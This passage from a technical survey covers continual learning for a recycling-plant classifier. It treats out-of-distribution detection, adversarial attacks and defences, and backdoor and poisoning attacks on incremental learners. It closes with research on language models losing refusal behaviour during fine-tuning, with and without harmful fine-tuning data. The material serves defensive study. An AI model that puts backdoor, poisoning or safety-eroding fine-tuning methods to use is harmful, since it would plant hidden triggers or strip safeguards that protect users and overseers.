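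All four remedies were developed for networks that keep training by gradient descent, so analytic classifiers need their own check. If CIFNet's small store of old feature vectors contains too few kinds of battery, for example, the metal output may be wrong with high confidence on the other kinds. A plant using CIFNet should test the classifier's confidence on old photographs that didn't contribute to the store.

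### Recognising what the model has never learned

A ceramic mug belongs to none of the six known materials, so even perfect calibration on those materials doesn't ensure that the classifier's confidence is reliable for the mug. For such objects, the plant needs an out-of-distribution detector, which scores how familiar each image looks. The system rejects images that score below a threshold.

The simplest score is the model's confidence. Another is based on energy:

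E(x) = −τ · log Σₖ exp(zₖ / τ)

Here τ is a temperature, often 1. Low energy suggests a known class. The energy is −4.0 for the battery photograph, with logits of 3, 1, 0 and 3.5, and would be −2.0 for a mug with logits of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

Researchers commonly report two measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector gives a random known image a higher familiarity score than a random unknown one. If three known images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two unknown ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the known image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%. The second measure, the false-positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of unknown images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept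 95% of known images.

#### Old classes look strange and strange objects look new

*OpenCIL* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) combined four incremental models (iCaRL, BiC, Weight Aligning and FOSTER) with 15 detectors of unknown inputs. The models learned CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and the unknown inputs for each dataset came from six other image collections. Nine detectors computed a score from the finished model. The other six trained an extra classifier head for detection and kept the original model frozen, so no detector could change the model's accuracy on known classes.

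Detection became worse as the models learned more tasks, falling quickly at first and then levelling off. Miao and colleagues found two biases behind this:

- The models were less confident about old classes than about new ones, and often less confident than they were about unknown images. A detector therefore tends to reject old classes as unknown.
- When a model assigned an unknown image to a known class, it was much more confident if that class was new.

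After update 3, these biases would lead the plant to send many real batteries to the worker while confidently sorting a ceramic mug as plastic. Better classification didn't reliably prevent this. The two most accurate models on CIFAR-100 also had the best average detection scores, but this pattern didn't hold on ImageNet.

Their remedy, Bi-directional Energy Regularization (BER), trains an additional head with two kinds of blended images. A blend of two different new classes, such as a bottle and a shirt, serves as an imitation unknown and should get high energy. A blend of an old exemplar with a new image counts as a known input and should get low energy, which also adds variety to the few old images. For a blend m̃ of this second kind, the loss is the average of

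max(0, E(m̃) + 5)²

so there is no penalty once the energy is below −5. The corresponding formula for new classes in the paper has its signs reversed. As printed, it would push the imitation unknowns towards low energy, so a developer should check the published code before using it.

The table compares the results of BER and the plain energy score, averaged over the six unknown collections and all updates. Each cell gives AUROC and then the false-positive rate, in per cent.

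| Model | CIFAR-100, energy | CIFAR-100, BER | ImageNet, energy | ImageNet, BER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 70.4 / 83.7 | 74.2 / 78.9 | 65.6 / 91.9 | 68.8 / 87.5 |
| BiC | 69.8 / 82.0 | 71.8 / 77.8 | 70.2 / 89.6 | 71.9 / 86.8 |
| Weight Aligning | 73.0 / 81.2 | 76.8 / 75.6 | 66.6 / 92.2 | 69.1 / 87.6 |
| FOSTER | 75.8 / 77.2 | 76.4 / 74.6 | 69.4 / 90.5 | 70.5 / 87.4 |

BER had the best AUROC for every model on both data sets, but the results were still poor. At the usual threshold, about three-quarters of unknown images would pass as known on CIFAR-100, and nearly nine in ten on ImageNet. This false-positive rate varies greatly with the kind of unknown input. In one set of tests with BER, it was 46% for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs in CIFAR-100, but 93% for photographs of house numbers.

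#### Detection without stored images

BER needs exemplars, but *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* presents BUILD, a method for operators who can't keep any. BUILD starts from a frozen, pretrained vision transformer and gives each task its own adapters and classifier head, trained only on that task's images. For a new image, every head produces a familiarity score. The highest score decides the class, but the system rejects the image if that score is too low. Good detectors therefore help identify the task, as Kim and colleagues' theorem predicts.

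The paper compares BUILD with MORE, which has the same structure but also trains its heads to reject stored images from other tasks. BUILD did best with energy combined with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for the spread of the features. MORE uses the same distance with softmax probabilities. All figures are percentages.

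| Data set | BUILD accuracy | BUILD AUROC | MORE accuracy | MORE AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 89.8 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 73.5 | 81.0 | 70.4 | 81.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 69.0 | 78.4 | 69.9 | 80.0 |

BUILD roughly matches MORE without storing images, though it keeps some statistics about old classes, including their average features. Its training took about half as long as MORE's, and it was less sensitive to the choice of score. With the energy score alone, MORE's accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks fell to 4.7%, while BUILD still reached 69.4%.

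The AUROC values are higher than in OpenCIL, but the two sets of results aren't comparable. BUILD started from a large pretrained network, and its unknown images came from classes that the model had not yet learned. (The pretraining left out 389 ImageNet classes that resemble those in the CIFAR collections, which makes the test more convincing.)

### Testing an updated model

Classes that are still to come make convenient unknown inputs. After update 2, the camera knows glass, batteries, paper and metal, so photographs of plastic and textiles test whether it can reject what it hasn't learned. The plant can combine this with a calibration test:

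1. **Set aside labelled photographs of every material.** If the plant fits a temperature or a threshold to some of them, it needs others for the final test.
2. **Measure calibration for each task before and after temperature scaling.** The largest increase in ECE on any task shows whether the temperature helped one group of materials at the expense of another. As with accuracy, batteries need their own figure.
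3. **Use fewer bins for small test sets.** With ten photographs in a bin at 70% confidence, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated camera an average gap of about 11 points. For 100 battery photographs, it is safer to compare average confidence with accuracy in two or three bins.
4. **Test the rule that the plant will actually use.** If a worker checks everything below 80% confidence, the most important number is how many batteries the camera puts in the wrong bin with at least 80% confidence.
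5. **Set the rejection threshold on known materials, then test it on the classes not yet added.** The threshold needs setting again after every update, because training changes the logits. The plant should report AUROC and the share of unknown objects accepted, separately for each future class.
6. **Count the known objects rejected, material by material.** With equal numbers of all six materials, a threshold that accepts 98% of five of them and 80% of batteries still accepts 95% overall. One battery in five would then go to the worker, which is safe only if the worker has time to check them all.
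7. **Add objects that the plant never intends to teach the camera.** After the last planned update, no future classes remain to test with. Gas canisters and ceramic mugs will still arrive on the belt, and accepting a canister as metal could be as dangerous as missing a battery.

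## Testing against manipulated inputs and poisoned training data

Mugs and gas canisters end up on the belt by accident, but an attacker can cause errors deliberately by altering what the camera sees or tampering with the photographs for the next update. Tests on clean photographs can miss both kinds of attack.

### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Work on images usually limits the alteration like this:

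‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Each value in the altered image x′ may differ from the original by at most ε. With ε = 8/255, each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see.

Such small changes matter because their effects add up across the image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose the camera's logit for battery is 2 higher than for glass, and this lead changes by 0.03 when any one value goes from its minimum to its maximum. Moving every value by 8/255 in the direction that shrinks the lead reduces it by 3,072 × 0.03 × 8/255 = 2.9, so the camera now reports glass.

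Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after an attack has searched for a harmful alteration within the limit. The search may miss some harmful alterations, so the measured value may be too high but not too low. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common search method, repeatedly takes small steps that raise the loss and brings any value that exceeds the limit back within it. AutoAttack combines several attacks that need no tuning and usually finds more errors than PGD.

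The main defence is adversarial training, which solves a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed x′ of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

The inner maximization finds the altered image with the highest loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights θ to lower that loss. In practice, a few PGD steps approximate the maximum. Each step requires computing a gradient, so training becomes several times slower.

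### Why robustness can disappear while accuracy stays

Clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images, depends only on which logit is highest, while robustness also depends on how large its lead is and how quickly that lead shrinks when the pixels change. Suppose the battery logit leads the metal logit by 2, and the worst allowed alteration reduces that lead by 1.5. If an update cuts the lead to 1, the network still classifies the clean photograph correctly but misclassifies the altered one. The same happens if the lead stays at 2 but the network becomes more sensitive, so that the alteration reduces the lead by 2.5. Neither change would appear in an accuracy matrix for clean photographs.

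Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, described this loss as the forgetting of adversarial robustness. They also showed that an undefended model has almost no adversarial robustness. On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, iCaRL with 2,000 exemplars had 67.2% accuracy on clean images, but only 1.0% under PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack.

Methods that protect clean accuracy can make robustness worse. In *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2023) added adversarial training to many existing methods. On CIFAR-10 without exemplars, a variant of Learning without Forgetting had a clean accuracy of 40.2%, compared with 19.0% for adversarial training alone. But its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower, at 14.8% compared with 16.3%. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, its clean accuracy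 was 58.0% compared with 19.1%, but its robust accuracy was 3.2% compared with 6.5%.

#### Few exemplars, many attacks

Replay leaves the old classes with far fewer images than the new ones, and adversarial training adds to the problem. In the plant's third update, each old material has 150 exemplars and each new one has 2,000 photographs. Adversarial training makes an altered copy of every image, so the camera trains on about 13 altered plastic objects for every altered battery. Some of the altered plastic objects resemble batteries, and there are few real batteries to keep the boundary between the two classes from shifting.

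Kwon and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness through Adeversarial Training in Class Incremental Continual Learning*, isolated this effect in a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes of points. In the imbalanced version, one class had nine times as many training examples as the other.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, ordinary | 100.0% | 43.6% |
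| Balanced, adversarial | 99.2% | 69.6% |
| Imbalanced, ordinary | 100.0% | 46.2% |
| Imbalanced, adversarial | 93.4% | 52.6% |

Class imbalance alone did no harm here, but combined with adversarial training it pushed the decision boundary into the smaller class. This lowered accuracy on clean inputs and removed most of the gain in robustness.

Cho and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. With plain adversarial training, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 23.9% with 2,000 exemplars to 19.3% with 500 and 16.3% with none. A model that is robust only on the last of five tasks can't score above 20%, so very little robustness on the old classes survived without exemplars.

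Kwon and Kim propose adversarially training a separate, temporary network on only the new classes. The main model then trains on altered images generated with this network, which mostly imitate other new classes, along with clean new images and exemplars. With 200 exemplars on CIFAR-10, plain replay had a clean accuracy of 49.5% and a robust accuracy of 13.2%. Ordinary adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 45.5% and raised robust accuracy to 18.4%, while using the separate network gave 50.2% and 20.1%. However, the robustness test used only four PGD steps, which is a weak attack.

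### TABA: blending images near the boundary

Bai and colleagues suspected that iCaRL's exemplars were poorly suited to keeping a model robust, because herding picks images that represent the centre of a class, while attacks succeed near the edge. Replacing some of the exemplars with edge images lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 16.7% to 10.9%, perhaps because edge images represent their class poorly.

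Task-Aware Boundary Augmentation (TABA) therefore keeps the usual exemplars and creates new training images near the boundary:

1. In each pass through the data, adversarial training produces altered images. If the model misclassifies one, TABA marks its original as a boundary image.
2. In the next pass, TABA uses mixup to blend a boundary image of an old class with one of a new class. It keeps λ, the old image's share of the blend, between 0.45 and 0.55.
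3. The model trains on adversarially altered versions of the blends, with both a classification loss and a distillation loss.

A blended image of a battery and a tin can would count as about half battery and half metal. Pairing old images with new ones also gives each old class more training images.

The tests used five equal tasks, 2,000 exemplars and ε = 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
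|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL with adversarial training | 60.4% | 36.8% | 16.7% | 46.7% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| The same with ordinary mixup | 47.0% | 33.1% | 20.4% | 46.6% | 16.9% | 10.0% |
| The same with TABA | 66.0% | 38.4% | 19.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 11.2% |

On CIFAR-10, TABA raised both clean and robust accuracy, while mixup gained slightly more robustness under AutoAttack but lost much clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 the gains were small, and the choice of boundary images doesn't seem to explain them. When Bai and colleagues added TABA's parts to mixup one at a time, restricting the blends to boundary images lowered robust accuracy from 20.4% to 15.5%. Pairing old images with new ones hardly changed it, and narrowing the range of λ raised it back to 19.7%.

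Cho and colleagues couldn't reproduce the benefit. No code for TABA was public, so they wrote their own version, which got 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with λ = 0.5. Its best result was 24.2% with λ = 0, which by TABA's definition leaves no old image in the blend. Their version of iCaRL with adversarial training reached 25.9% without TABA, which is also higher than TABA's original result. The two groups' training details may differ, but a developer has little reason to expect much from TABA.

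### FLAIR: separate logits and a flat loss

Cho and colleagues' method, Flatness-preserving Adversarial Incremental learning for Robustness (FLAIR), addresses two other problems. The first is a conflict between learning new classes and distillation. An attack on a tin-can photograph often raises the logit for the battery class. Cross-entropy over all the classes then pushes that logit down, while distillation pulls it toward the old model's value.

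FLAIR avoids the conflict by computing the classification loss on the logits for the new classes alone. The logits for the old classes only have to match the old model's output for the same altered image.

The second problem is that the loss surface changes shape. In a robust model the loss is fairly flat around each image, so small changes to the pixels have little effect. Training on new classes can make it steep again. Keeping the slope and curvature from changing would require expensive calculations, so FLAIR uses an approximation. For an alteration δ,

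Δf = f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀH(x)δ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. The difference between the outputs for the altered and the clean image therefore contains information about both slope and curvature. FLAIR computes this difference for the old and the updated model, and penalises any mismatch. If an alteration lowers the old model's battery logit by 0.4 and the updated model's by 1.8, the penalty pushes the updated model back towards 0.4.

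The whole loss is

L = L_new(x′, y) + α · L_distill(x′) + β · D(Δf_updated, Δf_old)

where D measures the mismatch. The last term only compares the models in the direction of the attack and on the images available during the update. It can therefore miss a steep slope elsewhere.

Cho and colleagues measure how much robustness a model forgot using robust backward transfer (R-BWT), which is backward transfer computed from accuracy under PGD. A value of −20 means old tasks lost 20 points of robust accuracy on average. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 split into five tasks and CIFAR-100 split into ten, with 2,000 exemplars. The models trained against 10-step PGD, and the tests used 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, all with ε = 8/255. FLAIR+ adds more varied image transformations during training.

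| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD / AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 R-BWT | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD / AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 R-BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with replay | 52.7% | 24.3% / 23.9% | −59.4 | 19.3% | 7.3% / 7.2% | −29.2 |
| iCaRL with adversarial training | 57.8% | 27.3% / 25.9% | −13.5 | 36.5% | 9.7% / 8.2% | −17.9 |
| TABA | 59.9% | 25.3% / 24.2% | −18.8 | 28.4% | 8.0% / 7.2% | −22.1 |
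| FLAIR | 63.8% | 30.3% / 27.7% | −12.1 | 38.7% | 17.0% / 13.5% | −7.9 |
| FLAIR+ | 61.3% | 33.4% / 30.1% | −12.5 | 38.0% | 18.0% / 14.4% | −8.4 |

FLAIR+ was the most robust method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it still misclassified about 70% of CIFAR-10 images and 86% of CIFAR-100 images after an attack. Its lead was larger on SVHN, where its accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.1%, compared with 26.7% for the best competing method.

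Like ordinary forgetting scores, robust backward transfer can make a method look better because it learned less in the first place. FLAIR's final accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 30.3% over five equal tasks. Even if all of that came from the four old tasks, they would average only 38%. Adding back the accuracy they lost gives at most 50% just after the model learned them. Plain adversarial training lost 59 points, so it must have started at 59% or more. Part of FLAIR's better score therefore comes from having less robust accuracy to lose.

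The flatness penalty, which gives the method its name, also improved robustness less than the image transformations did. Without exemplars on CIFAR-10, separate logits with distillation gave 15.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the flatness penalty raised this to 17.0%, and then adding the image transformations raised it to 20.5%. The penalty did reduce forgetting, from −28.4 to −22.1 before the transformations were added.

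### AdvCL: using alterations to reduce forgetting

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, apply similar ideas to a language model. Their method, AdvCL, changes the vectors that represent the words, since a word can't change by a fraction of a step as a pixel can. It has three parts:

- Intra-Smooth is adversarial training on these vectors.
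- Proto-Clip penalises texts whose features come too close to the average for the current task.
- Inter-Align shifts the vectors so that a text's features move towards the average for the previous task, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway.

They tested it on Llama 3.2 with three billion weights, which learned six text tasks one after another, from detecting anger in tweets to writing headlines. Training changed only small matrices added to the network. Scores are accuracy for the four classification tasks and word overlap with a reference text for the other two. Scores under attack are averages over five kinds of attack.

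| Method | Clean score | Clean forgetting | Attacked score | Attacked forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one task after another | 55.2 | 3.4 | 37.5 | 8.8 |
| With Intra-Smooth alone | 55.9 | 2.7 | 43.2 | 4.0 |
| With all of AdvCL | 56.6 | 1.5 | 44.2 | 2.8 |

The top row again shows robustness falling faster than clean performance. Most of the improvement under attack comes from Intra-Smooth, and therefore from ordinary adversarial training. The clean gain of 1.4 points is uncertain because each task had only 200 test examples. A real effect would probably also vary smoothly with the strength of the alterations, but the clean score was 55.9 at a strength of 0.10, 53.9 at 0.15 and 56.7 at 0.30.

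AdvCL adds about 37.5% to the computation and stores no old data apart from the averages. But its results provide little evidence about adding classes to a camera's classifier, because the instruction before each text identifies the task.

### Proving that an update preserved a property

Unlike a test, which can only find failures, a proof can rule them out for a precisely stated set of inputs. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, try to keep such a proof valid when the network is updated. Their experiments are on classifiers, so "regression" in the title seems to have its software meaning, an update that breaks something that used to work.

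Each proven property has a certificate that gives a range for every neuron, and each layer's ranges must follow from those of the layer before. If the last layer's ranges put battery above every other class, the prediction can't change for any input in the starting range.

Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ + b, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The weighted sum without b lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the certificate allows the neuron values from 0.8 to 1.8, b can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. An update that moves b to 0.2 breaks the certificate, and moving b back to 0.5 repairs it.

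Pham and Sun use this repair as a last resort. They first add a few artificial training examples from each certified range, labelled by the old model, and penalise neurons that leave their ranges. After training, they check every property again. If a certificate leaves no room for a repair, they widen its ranges as far as the property allows before repairing.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on ten classes split into five tasks. After the first task, they proved for 25 test images that no alteration up to a small size ε would change the network's prediction. The table shows for how many of these images the guarantee still held after the fifth task.

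| Method | MNIST proofs kept | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 proofs kept | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update, no old data | 0 of 25 | 19.5% | 0 of 25 | 17.4% |
| Certified update, no old data | 25 of 25 | 34.2% | 25 of 25 | 18.2% |
| Ordinary update, 20% of old data | 25 of 25 | 90.1% | 8 of 25 | 45.8% |
| Certified update, 20% of old data | 25 of 25 | 89.5% | 25 of 25 | 33.8% |

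The certified update without old data kept all 25 proofs on MNIST, but the network misclassified every digit from 2 to 7. The guarantee covers only those 25 images and others very close to them. On CIFAR-10, ε was 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the usual 0–255 pixel scale. Any change to an image stored in that format would exceed this limit, so the proof doesn't rule out any real attack on a stored image.

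The method looks more useful for properties that cover a whole range of situations. Pham and Sun also retrained 42 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each proven never to give certain advice under certain conditions. Ordinary retraining broke this property in five networks. The certified version preserved it in all 42, as did keeping 20% of the old data. Networks of this kind have a few hundred neurons. The certified method requires verifying the network, which is still difficult for much larger ones.

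### What makes a robustness test credible

Weak attacks make models look more robust than they are. Kwon and Kim measured 12.7% robust accuracy for undefended iCaRL on CIFAR-10 with four PGD steps, while Bai and colleagues measured 1.0% with seven steps and 0.0% with AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues stored more exemplars, which would normally help, so the stronger attacks are the most likely reason for their lower figures. For TABA, replacing PGD with AutoAttack halved robust accuracy.

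A developer who reports robust accuracy should therefore do the following:

- State the limit ε and what the attacker knows. The attacks here assume full access to the weights, so the results may be too pessimistic for a camera whose weights are secret.
- Attack the updated model afresh. Altered images made for the old model exploit the old model's weaknesses, and the new one may have others.
- Use more PGD steps than in training, as well as attacks of a different kind that don't rely on the gradient. A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without making the model any safer.
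- Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack. AutoAttack isn't always the strongest, and in one of Cho and colleagues' tests a model scored 18.3% under PGD and 19.1% under AutoAttack.
- Show clean and robust accuracy for each class after each update, because a robust average can hide a complete loss on batteries.

Stickers, dirt and crushed packaging are more likely on the plant's belt than changes to individual pixels, which require access to the camera's data. Someone with that access could probably do damage in simpler ways. A limit of 8/255 per pixel covers none of these physical changes, so photographs of batteries altered in these ways would be a more useful test for this plant than AutoAttack. Both kinds of test matter for face recognition at a door, where someone gains by fooling the system.

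### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to damage or control the trained model. In class-incremental learning, an attacker has a new chance to do this at every update, and methods that prevent forgetting can also preserve the effects of the poisoned data.

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes a model give a wrong answer when an input carries a hidden mark, but behave normally otherwise. *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (Umer, Dawson and Polikar, 2020) tested a backdoor attack against elastic weight consolidation (EWC). *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (Umer and Polikar, 2021) extended the attack to other penalty methods and to replay of generated images, using a mark that people can't see.

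Most other attacks on continual learning, such as BrainWash (2024), are also designed to make a model forget. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) instead try to stop a model from learning new classes. Some of their attacks swap labels or images, and others use the model's gradients to make small changes to images.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | What the attacker controls | What the attacker wants |
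|---|---|---|---|
| Umer and colleagues | Training data, but not the weights | 1% of the data in some updates, and a visible mark on later inputs | Errors on an earlier task |
| Umer and Polikar | Training data and the general type of method, but not the weights | The same, with an invisible mark | Errors on an earlier task |
| Kluss and Bunzel, swapping | Data from one update and a label from another | All the images or labels in one update | New classes that the model can't learn |
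| Kluss and Bunzel, gradients | Also the training method and the model, or a close copy | Small changes to many images in one update | New classes that the model can't learn, or forgetting |

#### Damage from backdoors

Umer and colleagues trained a network on permuted MNIST, where it learned the same ten digits five times, each time with the pixels shuffled differently. The attacker aimed to cause errors on the first task but poisoned only the later ones. With 1% poison in all four later tasks, accuracy on clean images from the first task was 98.0%, compared with 97.8% without an attack. When half of the test images carried the attacker's mark, accuracy dropped to 68.6%, which means the model got only about 39% of the marked images right.

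When only the last two tasks were poisoned, the model still classified about 83% of marked images correctly. This result is a reason for caution about the paper's claim that poisoning 1% of a single task can easily compromise a model.

The attack was hard to detect in ordinary tests, since average accuracy on clean images over all tasks fell only from 97.1% to 96.5%. EWC also helps the attacker because it protects the weights that store the backdoor along with the useful ones. Its importance scores don't distinguish between the two.

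The 2021 study included split MNIST as a class-incremental test. Umer and Polikar report that 1% poisoned data was again enough to compromise the models, even when the mark was invisible. Penalty methods hardly work in this setting even without poisoning, so the results for generated replay matter more. Replay gives some natural protection because it keeps showing the model clean versions of the old images, but Umer and Polikar argue that an attacker who knows about it can adapt.

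#### Damage from blocked learning

Kluss and Bunzel added one class at a time on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked iCaRL, the expanding network DER, and the replay method ER-ACE. They ran 4,480 simulations, including some without attacks for comparison.

A crude attack labeled one class's images as a class the model would learn later. Accuracy on the later class fell by up to 62% with iCaRL on MNIST and by up to 40% with DER on CIFAR-10, even though that class's own training data was clean. Small changes to a new class's own images brought accuracy on that class close to zero in most cases. Without an attack, DER scored above 80%.

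The most worrying version of this attack would make small changes to the data in one update to stop the model from learning from the next one, even though the later data is clean. Tests of this gave mixed results. In one variant, DER learned the next class as well as it did without an attack, and iCaRL learned it better in five of eight cases. In another, accuracy on the next class fell by up to 10% in some cases and rose in others. Accuracy on the poisoned update's own classes fell much more, by up to 70%.

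Kluss and Bunzel warn that such attacks are hard to detect during the poisoned update, but the difficulty depends on the test data. If the plant trains the camera on photographs of batteries all labelled "textiles", it won't recognise batteries afterwards. Testing it with clean, correctly labelled battery photographs would reveal this at once, although testing with photographs from the same poisoned source might not.

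### How much of this applies to real systems

The poisoning experiments trained small networks on handwritten digits or tiny photographs. None tested a model with a large, frozen, pretrained extractor, where poison could affect only the head or a few added layers. Kluss and Bunzel also had no time to vary the class order, so some of the differences they report may come from particular pairs of classes.

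Some assumptions about the attacker are more realistic than others. An attacker could plausibly control 1% of the data if the images come from the internet, customers or an outside labelling firm, but only an insider, a dishonest supplier or someone who has broken into the database could plausibly control every image in an update. The gradient attacks also require access to the model or a good copy of it. For a backdoor, the attacker has to put the mark on real objects later, and it has to remain recognizable on camera despite dirt and changing angles.

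Attackers therefore have little reason to put a backdoor in the model at most sorting plants. A bad batch of labels there is far more likely to be a mistake than an attack, and the same checks help with both.

#### Checks before and after an update

**Recording where every image and label came from** lets the plant remove a source's images from the training data and the exemplar store if that source turns out to be bad. The plant can then repeat the update from a copy of the model saved before the poisoning, since deleting the images alone doesn't remove what the model learned from them.

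**Someone who hasn't seen the original labels can relabel a random sample to look for false ones.** If 1% of the labels are false, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. This check can catch both kinds of backdoor in the table, even when the mark is invisible, because the attacker also changes the label. It can't catch the gradient attacks if the labels remain correct. False labels that all name the same class and come from the same source are more suspicious than scattered ones.

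**The plant should test every old and new class on photographs from a trusted source.** It can take and label these itself, and should keep them away from anyone who supplies training data. This test would detect the large accuracy losses in Kluss and Bunzel's experiments, but not a backdoor, which hardly changes accuracy on clean images.

**The plant can train a second model without the new outside data if it has enough trusted data.** It can then run both models on objects from the belt and have a worker check the ones they classify differently. If the outside data contain a backdoor, objects with the mark that triggers it should be among them. The comparison can't reveal a mark that hasn't yet appeared on the belt.

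**When a new class is unusually hard to learn, repeating its update from an older copy of the model can help locate the cause.** If the camera learns textiles poorly after update 2 but well from the copy saved before it, the data for update 2 are the first place to look for poisoning, although an honest mistake in those data could have the same effect.

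## Safety behaviour lost when language models are fine-tuned

Updating a model can weaken its learned behaviours as well as its recognition of classes. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with arson. When a company fine-tunes such a model by continuing its training on the company's own examples, the model often refuses fewer harmful requests, even if all the examples are harmless.

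Suppose the sorting plant fine-tunes a language model to answer staff questions, using examples about conveyor belts and shift plans. Afterwards the model answers these questions well, but it may also explain how to rig a battery to set fire to someone's house.

### What carries over from classes

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat this as catastrophic forgetting with two tasks. The first task is safety training, on a set of requests with suitable answers, and the second is the customer's data. If θ_safe stands for the weights after safety training and θ* for the weights after fine-tuning, the aim is

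L_safe(θ*) ≈ L_safe(θ_safe)

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers only the loss on the customer's data. Nothing in that data rewards the model for still refusing, just as nothing rewarded the camera for recognising batteries while it trained on metal. The counterpart of a forgetting score is the rise in harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. (Papers usually call this the attack success rate.)

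The analogy with class-incremental learning is limited because refusal isn't a class with its own logit. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a fixed vocabulary, so fine-tuning adds no new output that could outscore an old one. Many different wordings count as a refusal, and researchers usually have a second model judge the answers.

A model can also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. A model that refuses everything has a perfect score for harmful compliance but is useless, much like the camera that never learned a new material and had a forgetting score of zero. Measuring over-refusal takes a separate test with harmless requests that sound dangerous. For example, the plant's staff need an answer when they ask how to put out a battery fire.

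Finally, the new data can contradict the old. A customer's data may contain, by accident or on purpose, answers to harmful requests that the model was trained to refuse, whereas correctly labelled photographs of tin cans don't teach the camera that batteries are metal.

### Continual-learning methods applied to refusal

Alssum and colleagues first safety-trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that only sounded harmful. They then fine-tuned the models to solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K), classify film reviews by sentiment (SST2), or write Python programs.

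Most of the methods they compared are familiar from image classifiers. Dark Experience Replay stores safety examples together with the logits z that the safety-trained model gave them, and penalises any change:

L = L_user + λ · average of ‖f_θ(x) − z‖² over the stored examples

Refresh Learning also replays stored examples, but makes the model unlearn a little before each step. A-GEM is a version of GEM that needs less computation, and it also needs stored examples. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and Learning without Forgetting (LwF) store no examples. MagMax merges the weights from both stages of training by keeping the larger change to each weight.

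The table shows results for Llama 2 after fine-tuning on harmless data. Each cell gives harmful compliance and then the score on the new task, both in per cent. Harmful compliance is an average over three collections of harmful requests.

| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
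| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

The paper gives the rates before fine-tuning only in a chart, which shows that harmful compliance rises after fine-tuning. In the table, the three methods that use stored examples nearly eliminate harmful compliance and lower mathematics and programming scores by at most three points. LwF does much better at preserving safety behaviour than it did at adding classes, perhaps because the model doesn't have to compare new classes with old ones.

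#### When the new data are harmful too

In a second test, a tenth of the customer's examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. The next table adds Lisa, an existing defence for fine-tuning services that also trains on safety examples. Each cell shows the rate of harmful compliance, then the rate of over-refusal, in per cent.

| New task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lisa | Dark Experience Replay | LwF |
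|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 76.7 / 1.3 | 1.8 / 18.0 | 2.3 / 14.4 | 2.7 / 3.0 |
| Sentiment | 78.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 8.5 | 5.9 / 8.9 | 2.1 / 1.4 |
| Programming | 86.9 / 0.9 | 1.2 / 23.5 | 1.7 / 16.1 | 4.3 / 2.1 |

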